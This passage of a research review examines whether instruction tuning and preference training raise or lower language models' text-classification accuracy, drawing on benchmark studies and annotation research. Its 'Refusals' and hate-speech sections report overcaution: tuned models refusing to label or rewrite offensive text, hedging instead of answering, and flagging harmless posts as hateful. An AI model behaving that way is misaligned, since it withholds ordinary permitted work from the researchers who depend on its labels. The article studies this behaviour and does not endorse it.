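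Eleven of the other datasets require the model to write out an answer or extract names from a text. The researchers scored most of these by word overlap, which lowers the score of a correct answer written as a full sentence. They suspect that a conversational style explains some of the tuned models' losses, though they did not measure reply length.

Their results on MMLU's exam questions fit this suspicion. They scored MMLU from the probabilities of the answer options, so a wordy style could not affect the score, and the tuned model beat its base in 14 of the 18 pairs. For instance, the tuned Llama-3 70B scored 80.6% on MMLU and its base scored 79.1%, even though the tuned model's average over all tasks was 1.9 points lower. Much of the loss in the overall average must therefore come from other tasks, plausibly those with written answers.

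For FPB and FiQA, every prompt had five solved examples, which the researchers chose at random for each item. They tried three formats: no list of labels, a plain list, and lettered options. For the first two, they compared the labels' probabilities unadjusted, divided by length, and corrected using a generic ending such as "Answer:". They kept the highest of the seven scores, so an unsuitable format is less likely to create a gap between a base model and its tuned version. However, the published prompts are plain text without chat formatting, which may suit base models better.

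The measure was weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label, weighted by the number of items with that label. Rare labels therefore count for less than they do in macro-F1.

For each pair, İrsoy and colleagues published the best scores on FiQA and Headline and the λ that produced each, but not the separate scores of the base and tuned models. They left FPB out of this breakdown. The next table counts the best scores by λ.

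| | FiQA | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 235 | 20,547 |
| Pairs in which the tuned model scored highest | 7 | 1 |
| Pairs in which the base model scored highest | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs in which a mixture scored highest | 10 | 14 |
| Average λ of the best score | 0.82 | 0.42 |

On FiQA, the best version was usually the tuned model or a version close to it. The best λ was 5/8 or more in 17 of the 18 pairs. Full tuning gave the best FiQA score in seven pairs but the best overall average in none, although İrsoy and colleagues describe the results for individual datasets as similar to the overall trend.

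In Headline, by contrast, the best version was on average slightly closer to the base model. The tuned version of Mistral 7B v0.3 scored highest in its pair, while the base version scored highest for Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral Nemo and OLMo 2 13B.

Neither result shows how much accuracy tuning added or removed. With 235 items, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about five points, so the exact position of the FiQA peak means little for any single pair. The agreement among 17 pairs is stronger evidence, though all were tested on the same 235 items, and quirks in those items could have affected every pair. Headline has enough items to detect small differences, but the published figures do not show whether a peak at λ = 2/8 was five points above the tuned model or a tenth of a point. The two datasets suggest that the effect of tuning on classification varies with the task, even when the model,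 language and subject area stay the same.

### The cost in chat quality

Reducing the tuning's strength made the models worse at chat. In AlpacaEval 2.0, each model answers open-ended requests, and GPT-4o judges whether its reply is better than one from an earlier version of GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, corrected for length because judges tend to prefer longer replies.

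In the 17 pairs with a measurement, the mixture with the best task average had a win rate 0.93 to 16.64 points lower than the fully tuned model's. The drop was largest for Llama-2 70B because its best mixture was only a quarter of the way from the base model to the tuned one.

A less extreme mixture can avoid most of this loss, especially in large models. İrsoy and colleagues looked for mixtures that kept at least 99% of the tuned model's win rate. For Llama-3 70B, λ = 5/8 met this condition and raised the average score by 4.9%, from 66.6 to about 69.9, above the base model's 68.5. For Llama-2 70B, the same λ raised the score by 5.9%, to about 64.5, which reversed nearly all of the loss from tuning while preserving chat quality.

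Someone who only wants to label text can ignore the win rate and choose whichever λ works best on a set of labelled examples. They would then need to test it on different examples, since the best of nine scores is likely to be partly luck. The FiQA results suggest that for some tasks this search would select the tuned model itself.

### Solved examples as a substitute for tuning

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, investigated whether base models with examples in their prompts succeed at the same tasks as tuned models given no examples. They tuned the base versions of Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B themselves, using 20,000 examples from 37 of the datasets in the FLAN collection, so unlike İrsoy and colleagues, they knew exactly what the tuning data contained.

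The table shows their results on natural language inference for the 13-billion-parameter model, averaged over three tuning runs. QNLI, the only one of the three datasets missing from the tuning data, requires the model to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Dataset | Used in tuning | Guessing | Base, no examples | Base, with examples | Tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
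| MNLI | Yes | 33 | 32.1 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| SNLI | Yes | 33 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| QNLI | No | 50 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |

The gains on MNLI and SNLI are large, but the tuned model had been trained on those tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call a direct comparison of the scores unfair, because a few examples in a prompt cannot match thousands during tuning. QNLI is a better test of whether the benefit extends to new tasks, and there the tuned model scored ten points higher. However, its tuning included other inference datasets, and the base model did no better than guessing, so, as with T0, it had almost no accuracy to lose. The untuned code-davinci-002 did far better on MNLI when given examples, so a stronger base model would probably have left less room for improvement.

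However, with examples in its prompt, the base model scored one to seven points higher than the tuned model on each of six reasoning and arithmetic tasks unlike anything in the tuning data. The largest gap was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the base model scored 58.2% and the tuned model 51.0%. Both models scored close to chance on several of the others. None of the six is a typical text classification task, but the contrast with MNLI suggests that the content of the tuning data matters more than tuning itself.

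To test this directly, the researchers tuned four more versions of the model and measured them on MNLI and QNLI. They tuned one version on the target task itself, one on another inference task, one on tasks other than inference, and one only on tasks that involve writing text. Scores tended to be higher when the tuning tasks were closer to the target task. The trend was not statistically significant, which they attribute to having only two target tasks.

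The researchers' main finding is that the tuned model's scores across all the tasks correlate with those of the base model given examples. Mostly the same tasks were hard for both models, and the tuned model did not master any of the unfamiliar tasks that the base model failed. They conclude that tuning extends what the base model can already do without adding fundamentally new abilities. But the correlation doesn't show whether tuning lowers accuracy, because it would be perfect even if the tuned model scored exactly ten points lower than the base model on every task.

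In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) report much larger advantages for base models, including some without examples in the prompt, but their tests cover mathematics and clinical calculation, not classification. On GSM8K, the base version of Llama-3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems without examples, about 33 percentage points more than the tuned version. With eight examples, the base version led by about four points, 95.4% to 91.5%. On MedCalc, the clinical test, the base model did better in six of eight pairs when tested without examples.

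These figures give the share of problems that each model solved at least once in 20 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve 88% of problems. The measure therefore favors models that try varied approaches, as base models tend to do. It would be useless for classification, because 20 random guesses between two labels would almost always include the right one.

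Munjal and colleagues also generated attempts differently for base and tuned models. For base models, they started each attempt with a different likely first token and then always chose the most probable continuation. For tuned models, they drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, which can produce nearly the same reply many times. They left using one method for both to future work, so the size of the base models' lead is uncertain.

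The two largest gaps on MedCalc, 23 points for SmolLM-3B and 33 points for Llama-3 3B, are doubtful because the paper lists identical scores for the two base models in six of the seven categories of problem. Different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of scores is probably a mistake. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the results depended on the grading software. The base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than its tuned version with one program, but only 0.8 points higher with another. For Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, changing the program reversed which version scored higher.

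Examples can help either the base or the tuned model more. In this study, they helped the tuned model catch up with the base model on GSM8K, the reverse of most of the OpenAI classification results.

### Population statistics

The tests so far have one correct answer per item. Some other questions with a fixed list of answers have a correct distribution instead, such as the proportion of people in each income group. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can reproduce such distributions, using ten sources of data about the US population.

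One question in their benchmark is whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana. The researchers listed the possible answers with letters, read off the model's probability for each letter, and averaged over different orders of the options. They then compared the model's probabilities with the proportions in a national survey. In simplified form, the score for a question with more than two answers is

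score = 100 × max( 1 − D(model, survey) / D(uniform, survey), 0 )

D is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and "uniform" means an equal probability for every answer. If 60% of people give the first answer, 30% the second and 10% the third, a model with probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15 scores 62.5, and a model with 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 scores 0. Both models give the first answer the highest probability, so they would be equally accurate if the task were to pick one label.

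In an additional analysis, Plečko and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the scores of some models and lowered those of others, with no substantial difference overall. This provides no support for a general loss of accuracy, but it is a weak test because the models had little knowledge to lose. With this method of questioning, the best models scored an average of 22 out of 100 on the simpler questions and 17 on questions that specified several characteristics of a person.

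### Predicting what people will do

Base models have a much clearer advantage in predicting human decisions in some multi-round games. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 matched pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families on 10,050 such decisions.

In the bargaining game, for example, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value with each round. The model reads the rules and the conversation so far, then predicts whether the person will accept the latest offer. Shapira and colleagues used label scoring, dividing the probability of "accept" by the total probability of all permitted decisions. They then correlated these probabilities with people's actual decisions and, in each pair, counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

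The comparison excludes pairs in which either model gave the permitted words less than 80% of its probability on average, and pairs in which both models predicted poorly. The table shows the results for the remaining pairs. In a matrix game, two players choose at the same time, and a table of payoffs determines what each receives. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

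| Decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| Matrix games, single round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

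The base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds, but the tuned models did better when the players had no history. In bargaining, the tuned models won 61 comparisons and the base models 32 in the first round, but from the second round on the tuned models won only 4 and the base models 82. The base models' advantage in correlation was larger among bigger models.

Differences in prompt format do not explain this. In the main test, the tuned models received the chat format and the base models received plain text. The base models still won five times as often when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format. The base models did need the prompt to end with an unfinished line of computer-readable text in which only the decision was missing. With a less structured ending, the total probability they gave to the permitted words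 fell from about 90% to below 10%. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem after preference training, but here it affects the base models.

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning makes models predict what people approve of instead of what people do. Contractors who rate replies tend to like fairness and cooperation, while players also bluff and take revenge. In theory, reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting leads to the distribution

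P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to a player rejecting an insulting offer and 0.4 to accepting it. If acceptance earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 0.83. The new model would underestimate how often people reject such offers, even though nothing has removed its knowledge of how people behave.

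The results for single-round matrix games support this account. In these games, people's choices correlate fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The tuned models' predictions were closer to this solution than the base models' (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28, respectively), which helps when people play roughly that way. The researchers also note that a general loss of ability would have made the tuned models worse everywhere, not only in games with a history. However, they did not vary the tuning itself, so the link to what contractors approve of remains an inference.

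These results should not count as evidence that tuning lowers classification accuracy, even though they come from label scoring over a fixed list of options. An offer in a bargaining game has no correct response, and two people in the same position may decide differently. A film review that praises the film does have a correct label. A careful contractor would also approve of that label, so rewarding approved answers need not make the model less likely to choose it.

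A model can also have a high correlation but low accuracy. Suppose people accepted two offers and rejected two others, and a model assigns acceptance probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93 to the accepted offers and 0.70 and 0.68 to the rejected ones. The correlation is almost perfect because the model ranks the offers correctly. But if the model had to label each offer, it would choose "accept" every time and be wrong on two of the four.

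## Studies of models used to label research data

Many social scientists now use language models to label more texts than they could read themselves, for example to mark whether each of a million tweets supports a law. Studies of this labeling mostly compare tuned models with each other, with people, or with small classifiers trained for a single task. They rarely include a base model, so they are better evidence about which model to use than about how tuning affects accuracy.

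### FLAN, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on social-science tasks

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) tested 13 models on 25 English-language benchmarks without giving the models solved examples. Eighteen of the benchmarks are classification tasks, five require written explanations or summaries, and two require extracting information about events.

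Ziems and colleagues tested OpenAI models, along with FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2 models that have between 80 million and 20 billion parameters and had the same kind of instruction tuning as the original FLAN. The prompts listed the labels as lettered options. Where a model gave access to its probabilities, the researchers allowed only those letters as answers, but with models such as gpt-3.5-turbo, they could only make the letters more likely. They used up to 500 items per task and averaged each score over five wordings of the prompt.

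The table shows macro-F1 in per cent on nine of the classification tasks, with the number of labels in brackets. The implicit-hate task is to classify which kind of hate a text expresses, and the toxicity task is to predict whether a conversation will turn hostile.

| Task | Guessing | FLAN-UL2 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (6) | 16.7 | 70.8 | 36.8 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 50.6 |
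| Figurative language (4) | 25.0 | 62.3 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 48.6 | 17.5 |
| Implicit hate (6) | 16.7 | 32.0 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| Misinformation (2) | 50.0 | 77.4 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 55.0 | 26.9 |
| Stance (3) | 33.3 | 48.1 | 46.4 | 41.3 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| Empathy (3) | 33.3 | 34.7 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 6.4 |
| Politeness (3) | 33.3 | 53.4 | 33.1 | 39.4 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| Toxicity (2) | 50.0 | 48.2 | 41.8 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 55.4 |
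| Political slant of articles (3) | 33.3 | 38.8 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

On the full set of 18 tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo scored lower than its predecessor, text-davinci-003, on eight and higher on ten. Its largest losses were 19 points on misinformation and 16 on toxicity. GPT-4 scored lower than gpt-3.5-turbo on eight tasks. FLAN-UL2 beat gpt-3.5-turbo on 14 tasks and GPT-4 on ten, and its average score of 47.5 was about eight points higher than that of either model. On emotion, the second-smallest FLAN-T5 model scored 63.8, higher than any OpenAI model tested.

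FLAN-UL2 is also tuned, so its lead isn't evidence that tuning lowers accuracy. Its lead may mean that tuning on labelled tasks prepares a model for classification better than tuning for chat does. But the FLAN and OpenAI models also differ in their original training, and some of FLAN's tuning tasks may have resembled the tests.

The study's best evidence on preference training is its comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which added RLHF. The newer model scored higher on 14 of the 18 tasks, and the average rose from 35.1 to 39.0. Ziems and colleagues concluded that RLHF can improve classification, whereas Ye and colleagues blamed it for losses in the same series of models.

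The largest of these gains was on a two-label task about persuasion in conversations, where the score rose from 33.3 to 53.9. A model that gives every item the same label scores 33.3 when the two labels are equally common, because its F1 is 0.67 for that label and 0 for the other. Guessing would score about 50, so the newer model had probably stopped repeating one answer but had not learned to recognise persuasion. Without this task, the average gain would be 2.9 points instead of 3.8.

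On some tasks, GPT-4 scored lower than it would have by always giving the same label. Doing so would score about 33 on misinformation and 17 on empathy, but GPT-4 scored 26.9 and 6.4. A likely reason is that many of its replies matched none of the permitted letters. In early trials, Ziems and colleagues found that models hedged when uncertain, refused to engage with offensive language and gave answers outside the list. They added an instruction to choose a label even when unsure, but it may not have worked well enough with GPT-4. If so, those scores are a poor measure of how well GPT-4 could tell misinformation from reliable news.

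### The same tasks with current models

*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) repeated the 18 classification tasks with 19 language models available in September 2026, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. It used the same test items and the original prompts, plus a line asking the model how confident it was.

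The next table shows the best score without solved examples in the 2023 tests, and the lowest and highest scores among the 19 newer models. The last column shows scores for RoBERTa, a small language model that Ziems and colleagues trained separately on labelled examples of each task.

| Task | Best in 2023 | Lowest in 2026 | Highest in 2026 | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 70.8 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
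| Figurative language | 62.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 | 99.2 |
| Implicit hate | 32.3 | 17.8 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| Misinformation | 77.4 | 78.7 | 83.9 | 81.6 |
| Stance | 76.0 | 56.1 | 75.8 | 36.1 |
| Empathy | 35.9 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 71.6 |
| Politeness | 59.7 | 44.7 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| Toxicity | 55.4 | 41.7 | 63.0 | 64.6 |
| Political slant of articles | 51.5 | 46.0 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

The best newer model beat GPT-4's score on 16 of the 18 tasks, and on some tasks every newer model did. On the misinformation task, even the weakest of the 19 models tested in 2026 scored 52 points above GPT-4. That gap is easier to explain if GPT-4's answers were often unusable than if GPT-4 could not do the task.

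The datasets are public, so newer models may have been trained on the labels, which could also account for some of the improvement. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) avoided this problem in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* by testing GPT-4 on 27 annotation tasks from password-protected datasets.

Emotion is the clearest case in which an older and probably much smaller model still leads, with FLAN-UL2 scoring 70.8, nine points above the best 2026 score. However, the official labels for this task are unreliable. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 items on which no model they compared had matched the official label, and judged that label wrong in at least 18. A model trained on similar data may learn to reproduce such mistakes, which would raise its score without making it better at recognising emotions.

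Ibrahim and Zaki also tested a base model, Qwen3-0.6B, and a version that other developers had trained to choose from a list of labels. That training used reinforcement learning without human preferences. The reward was the outcome (whether the choice was right) minus the probability the model had given to that choice. Both versions answered by the same method, which allowed only option letters. The training raised the median macro-F1 from 27.8 to 36.1 and improved the score on 14 of 17 tasks.

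This comparison is matched, but it tests training designed for labelling rather than for chat. The base model's accuracy was also low to begin with, so it could not fall much. On stance and empathy, for example, the base model scored 16.7 and 16.9, about what it would score by giving the same answer every time. The toxicity score fell from 41.9 to 33.3, but both scores are worse than guessing.

### Small classifiers trained for one task

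Ziems and colleagues' RoBERTa classifiers beat the best language model of 2023 on 12 of the 17 tasks for which they published a RoBERTa score. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the classifiers still beat the best model of 2026 on nine. The newer models have nearly caught up on several of these, including toxicity and political slant, but RoBERTa leads by 40 points on empathy.

RoBERTa did poorly on some tasks. It scored 36.1 on stance, barely better than guessing, and 3.0 on a task with 23 features of Indian English. These low scores account for some of the cases where the language models outperformed it.

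*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models in Text Classification* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) also reports that small models trained on labelled examples outperformed GPT-4 and Claude Opus at classifying sentiment, stance and emotion when the large models were given no examples.

*Large Language Models for Text Classification* (*Sociological Methods & Research*, 2025) suggests that accuracy depends on both the size of the model and the difficulty of the task. It compared ten models, with tens of millions to hundreds of billions of parameters, on detecting the stance a text takes. It tested them with a prompt alone, with a prompt and a few examples, or after one of two kinds of training on labelled data. The largest models were generally the most accurate, even with few or no examples, but smaller trained models came fairly close at much lower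 cost.

*Large Language Models for Text Classification* found that instruction-tuned open-weight models could rival the best commercial ones on complex tasks. In that study, however, "instruction-tuning" means training on prompts combined with labelled examples of the task itself, so the result is evidence that training on a task helps, not that general instruction tuning does.

A trained classifier can also benefit from clues specific to its dataset. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) compared small classifiers with two current commercial models on posts from four mental-health forums on Reddit. Each post's correct label was the forum it appeared in. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest F1 for anxiety (84.6), just ahead of MentalBERT (83.1), a 110-million-parameter classifier whose pretraining included mental-health text. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 80.6.

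About 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a closely related word. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions from all posts, MentalBERT's score fell to 70.2 and Luna's to 72.0, which put Luna ahead. MentalBERT's lead on the original posts seems to depend on spotting a few words, which would be little help in finding anxious people who have not named their condition. Huynh and Pham did not repeat this test with Sonnet 5.

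If a chat model is less accurate than a trained classifier, that does not show that instruction tuning or preference training lowered its accuracy, because the classifier has learned from labelled examples of the task. A base model without those examples might trail the classifier by as much or more.

### Comparisons with human annotators

Chat models compare much more favorably with people paid small sums to label text online. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared gpt-3.5-turbo with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk at labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The texts came from four samples, the largest containing 2,382 tweets about content moderation. The tasks included judging whether a text was relevant to a subject, what stance it took and which of several topics it covered.

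Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of what the crowd workers cost. They measured accuracy as agreement with trained research assistants and counted only texts that two assistants had labeled the same way, which probably excluded many of the hardest texts.

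A model can be much more accurate than crowd workers without being highly accurate. On relevance, the simplest task, with only two labels, ChatGPT scored 70%, 81%, 83% and 59% on the four samples. The lowest score came from tweets posted in January 2023, which Gilardi and colleagues had added in case ChatGPT had memorised older ones. They attribute the low score mainly to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which their prompt gave no examples.

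ChatGPT was also more consistent than people. Two runs with little randomness gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained assistants and 56% for two crowd workers. This doesn't show that ChatGPT's labels were accurate, because a program that labelled every tweet "relevant" would be perfectly consistent.

Ziems and colleagues compared models with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

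κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

κ measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On misinformation, κ was 0.55 between FLAN-UL2 and the official labels, slightly higher than the 0.51 between human annotators. The best model's κ was between 0.40 and 0.65 on eight of 17 tasks, which Ziems and colleagues consider moderate to good. Agreement was poor on five others.

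Gilardi and colleagues used the same OpenAI model that performed so unevenly on the social-science benchmarks. It could be far more accurate than crowd workers and still be less accurate than FLAN-UL2, its own base model or a trained classifier, so beating crowd workers doesn't show whether tuning raised or lowered its accuracy.

### Harmless text labelled as hateful

Preference training often teaches models to avoid offensive content, so tuning might affect hate speech labelling more than other tasks. A tuned model might, for example, label too many texts as hateful.

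Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, looked for this problem in implicit hate speech, which expresses hatred without obviously hateful words. They tested Llama-2-7b-chat, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5 on three datasets, with six solved examples in each prompt and five styles of question. They compared each model's recall with its precision. Dividing recall by precision shows how much a model over-labels:

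recall / precision = number of texts flagged / number of hateful texts

A model with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60 flags one and a half times as many texts as it should.

When prompted to fill in "hateful" or "neutral", Llama had recall 12 to 33 points higher than its precision, depending on the dataset. On the Latent Hatred dataset, Mixtral's recall was 20 to 50 points higher than its precision for all five styles of question. GPT-3.5's precision was slightly higher than its recall.

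The mistakes were concentrated in texts that mention certain groups or subjects. For instance, the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home" has no hateful intent but contains words that often appear in hateful posts. Llama and Mixtral were much better balanced on ToxiGen, a dataset whose harmless texts rarely combine a sensitive group with a sensitive subject.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a base model, so the over-labelling could have come from the original training, the tuning or the prompts. GPT-3.5 was trained with RLHF but did not over-label, which suggests that preference training doesn't always cause the problem.

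OpenAI's models made a related mistake in the study by Ziems and colleagues. When sorting hateful texts into six kinds, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo applied the label "stereotypical" to 71% and 65% of the texts that belonged to the other five kinds. In a sample of errors, 86% of the texts mislabeled this way mentioned an identity group. The models seem to have treated the mention of a group as a stereotype, although the definition requires the text to link the group with a particular characteristic.

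In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model still over-labelled when it relabelled 7,838 texts that people had already labelled. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless. Its reported recall of 91.8% implies that it flagged roughly one in six of the harmless texts. Its overall accuracy of 86.6% equalled that of TweetHate, a specialised detector, but the two made different kinds of mistakes, and TweetHate had higher precision (89.2% against 81.7%).

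The tendency also varies between products. Fasching and Lelkes compared seven moderation systems on 1.3 million sentences, some of them neutral or positive. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Mistral's moderation service was the most likely to label a sentence as hate speech, while GPT-4o and Google's Perspective API were the most measured.

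Some current models under-label hate speech against particular groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) took hateful sentences from HateCheck, a standard test set, and changed only the group they attack. This changed the label for 10.5% of the sentence templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. When the target was women, the share of hateful sentences missed was 8.3 percentage points higher for Hy4 and 4.4 points higher for DeepSeek. A single over-labelling rate would not show these differences.

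### Refusals

A model may also refuse to label an offensive text. The effect on its measured accuracy depends on how researchers count refusals. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) counted them as "hate" labels because the refusal messages mentioned hateful or offensive language. Suppose a model labels 5 of 100 harmless posts as hateful and refuses to label 10 more. Its false-positive rate is 15% under this rule, but 5 out of 90, or 5.6%, if the researchers drop the refusals. On hateful posts, the rule counts every refusal as correct.

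In Huynh and Pham's recent anxiety study, GPT-5.6 Luna gave no valid label for 15.1% of the posts, while Claude Sonnet 5 labelled every one. The 15.1% may include refusals as well as replies in the wrong form. The rate hardly changed when Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions, so they think Luna was generally poor at following the instruction. They counted these replies as wrong, which helps explain why Luna had the lowest macro-F1 of the six systems (66.7) despite a competitive score for anxiety. They recommend publishing the share of usable replies alongside accuracy.

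Refusal rates on other kinds of task can be much higher, but they may not carry over to labelling. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite offensive text politely. They refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Llama-2-7b-chat refused to answer 51.4% of questions from opinion surveys, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused fewer than 10%. Models seem more likely to refuse to rewrite a hateful sentence or give a personal opinion than to refuse to give a one-word label.

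Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, came closer to testing whether safety training lowers accuracy. They compared how accurately hate speech was detected by ordinary chat models and by "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety training. The ordinary models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%). Uncensored models are usually tuned models that someone has altered to refuse less, so they are not a substitute for base models. Selvaganapathy and Nasim warn that the result reflects the models as people use them and does not isolate the effect of safety training.

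The size of the difference is also uncertain. In a 2025 version of the paper, Selvaganapathy and Nasim reported 78.7% accuracy for the ordinary models, almost ten points higher than in the other version, and the same 64.1% for the uncensored models. The ordinary models were more accurate in both versions, which is evidence against the idea that safety training makes a model worse at recognising hate speech. Ibrahim and Zaki's result for a base model doesn't settle the question, because the model scored 17.6 on classifying kinds of implicit hate, about what guessing would produce.

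## Explanations for lost accuracy and how they have been tested

Researchers have proposed several reasons why tuning might lower accuracy. The reward in preference training could favour the wrong label. Tuning could also damage what the model knows, make it pay less attention to the examples in its prompt, or make its answers overconfident and too alike. Only the effect on learning from examples has been tested directly on classification tasks with matched pairs of models. The evidence for the other explanations comes mostly from theory and from tests of question answering and mathematics, so their role in classification losses is inferred.

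### A reward that favours one label

RLHF maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from a known solution to this problem, which shows exactly how a reward changes a model's probabilities. For a prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π(y | x) of the possible replies y that maximise

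Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and π_ref is the model before preference training. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from π_ref. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

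where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all replies, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, rearrange the solution to get r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x), and put this in place of the reward in the first expression. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) )

Only the second term, β times the KL divergence between π and π*, depends on π, so the whole expression is largest when π equals π*. If people choose between replies with the probabilities that reward models assume, DPO has the same solution, as *FestDPO* (2026) also shows. The argument then applies to both methods.

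Suppose a model labels a toxic comment, giving "toxic" a probability of 0.55 and "not toxic" 0.45. The reward model scores "not toxic" 0.1 higher, perhaps because contractors tended to like replies that accuse nobody, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of "not toxic" by exp(0.1 / 0.2), or 1.65, which gives 0.74, while "toxic" stays at 0.55. Dividing both by their sum gives about 0.57 for "not toxic" and 0.43 for "toxic", so the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

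The same mechanism raises accuracy when correct labels get higher rewards. If the reward model instead scores "toxic" 0.1 higher, the probability of "toxic" rises from 0.55 to 0.67. Such a reward can also correct mistakes, for example by raising the probability of the correct label from 0.40 to 0.52.

Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why developers want this kind of change. If half of all people believe a misconception, a useful model should know about it but not repeat it half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid tempting false answers, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. The base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, but it improved greatly after RLHF.

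For two labels A and B, the formula simplifies to

log( π*(A) / π*(B) ) = log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β

A general preference for pleasant conversation is therefore not enough to change a label; the reward has to favour one label over the other. If the reward model adds the same amount to both labels' scores, or subtracts the same amount because both are curt, the difference r(A) − r(B) stays the same. A long, friendly reply may become more probable than either bare label, which matters to anyone who reads the written reply, but label scoring would still give the same answer.

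The formula also predicts which labels should change. With β at 0.2, a reward difference of just over 0.04 is enough to overturn a label to which the base model gave a probability of 0.55, but a label with a probability of 0.95 requires a difference of 0.59. Losses should therefore be concentrated on items where the base model was unsure. Labels should also shift from toxic to harmless, so that the model misses more toxic comments but mislabels fewer harmless ones. Accuracy could rise if the base model had been labelling too many comments as toxic.

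A direct test would compare the reward model's scores for the competing labels with the labels that changed during training. None of the preference-training experiments described earlier reports this comparison. OpenAI's plain PPO models lost about five points on SST at two sizes, but the published figures give only overall accuracy, not whether the new mistakes favoured one label. Llama-2-7b-chat and Mixtral labelled too much harmless text as hateful, the opposite of the error in the example, but that study had no base models for comparison. Only 3.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's comparison data were for classification, so its reward model may have learned little about which labels were correct, and the small differences in its scores between labels could have been largely accidental.

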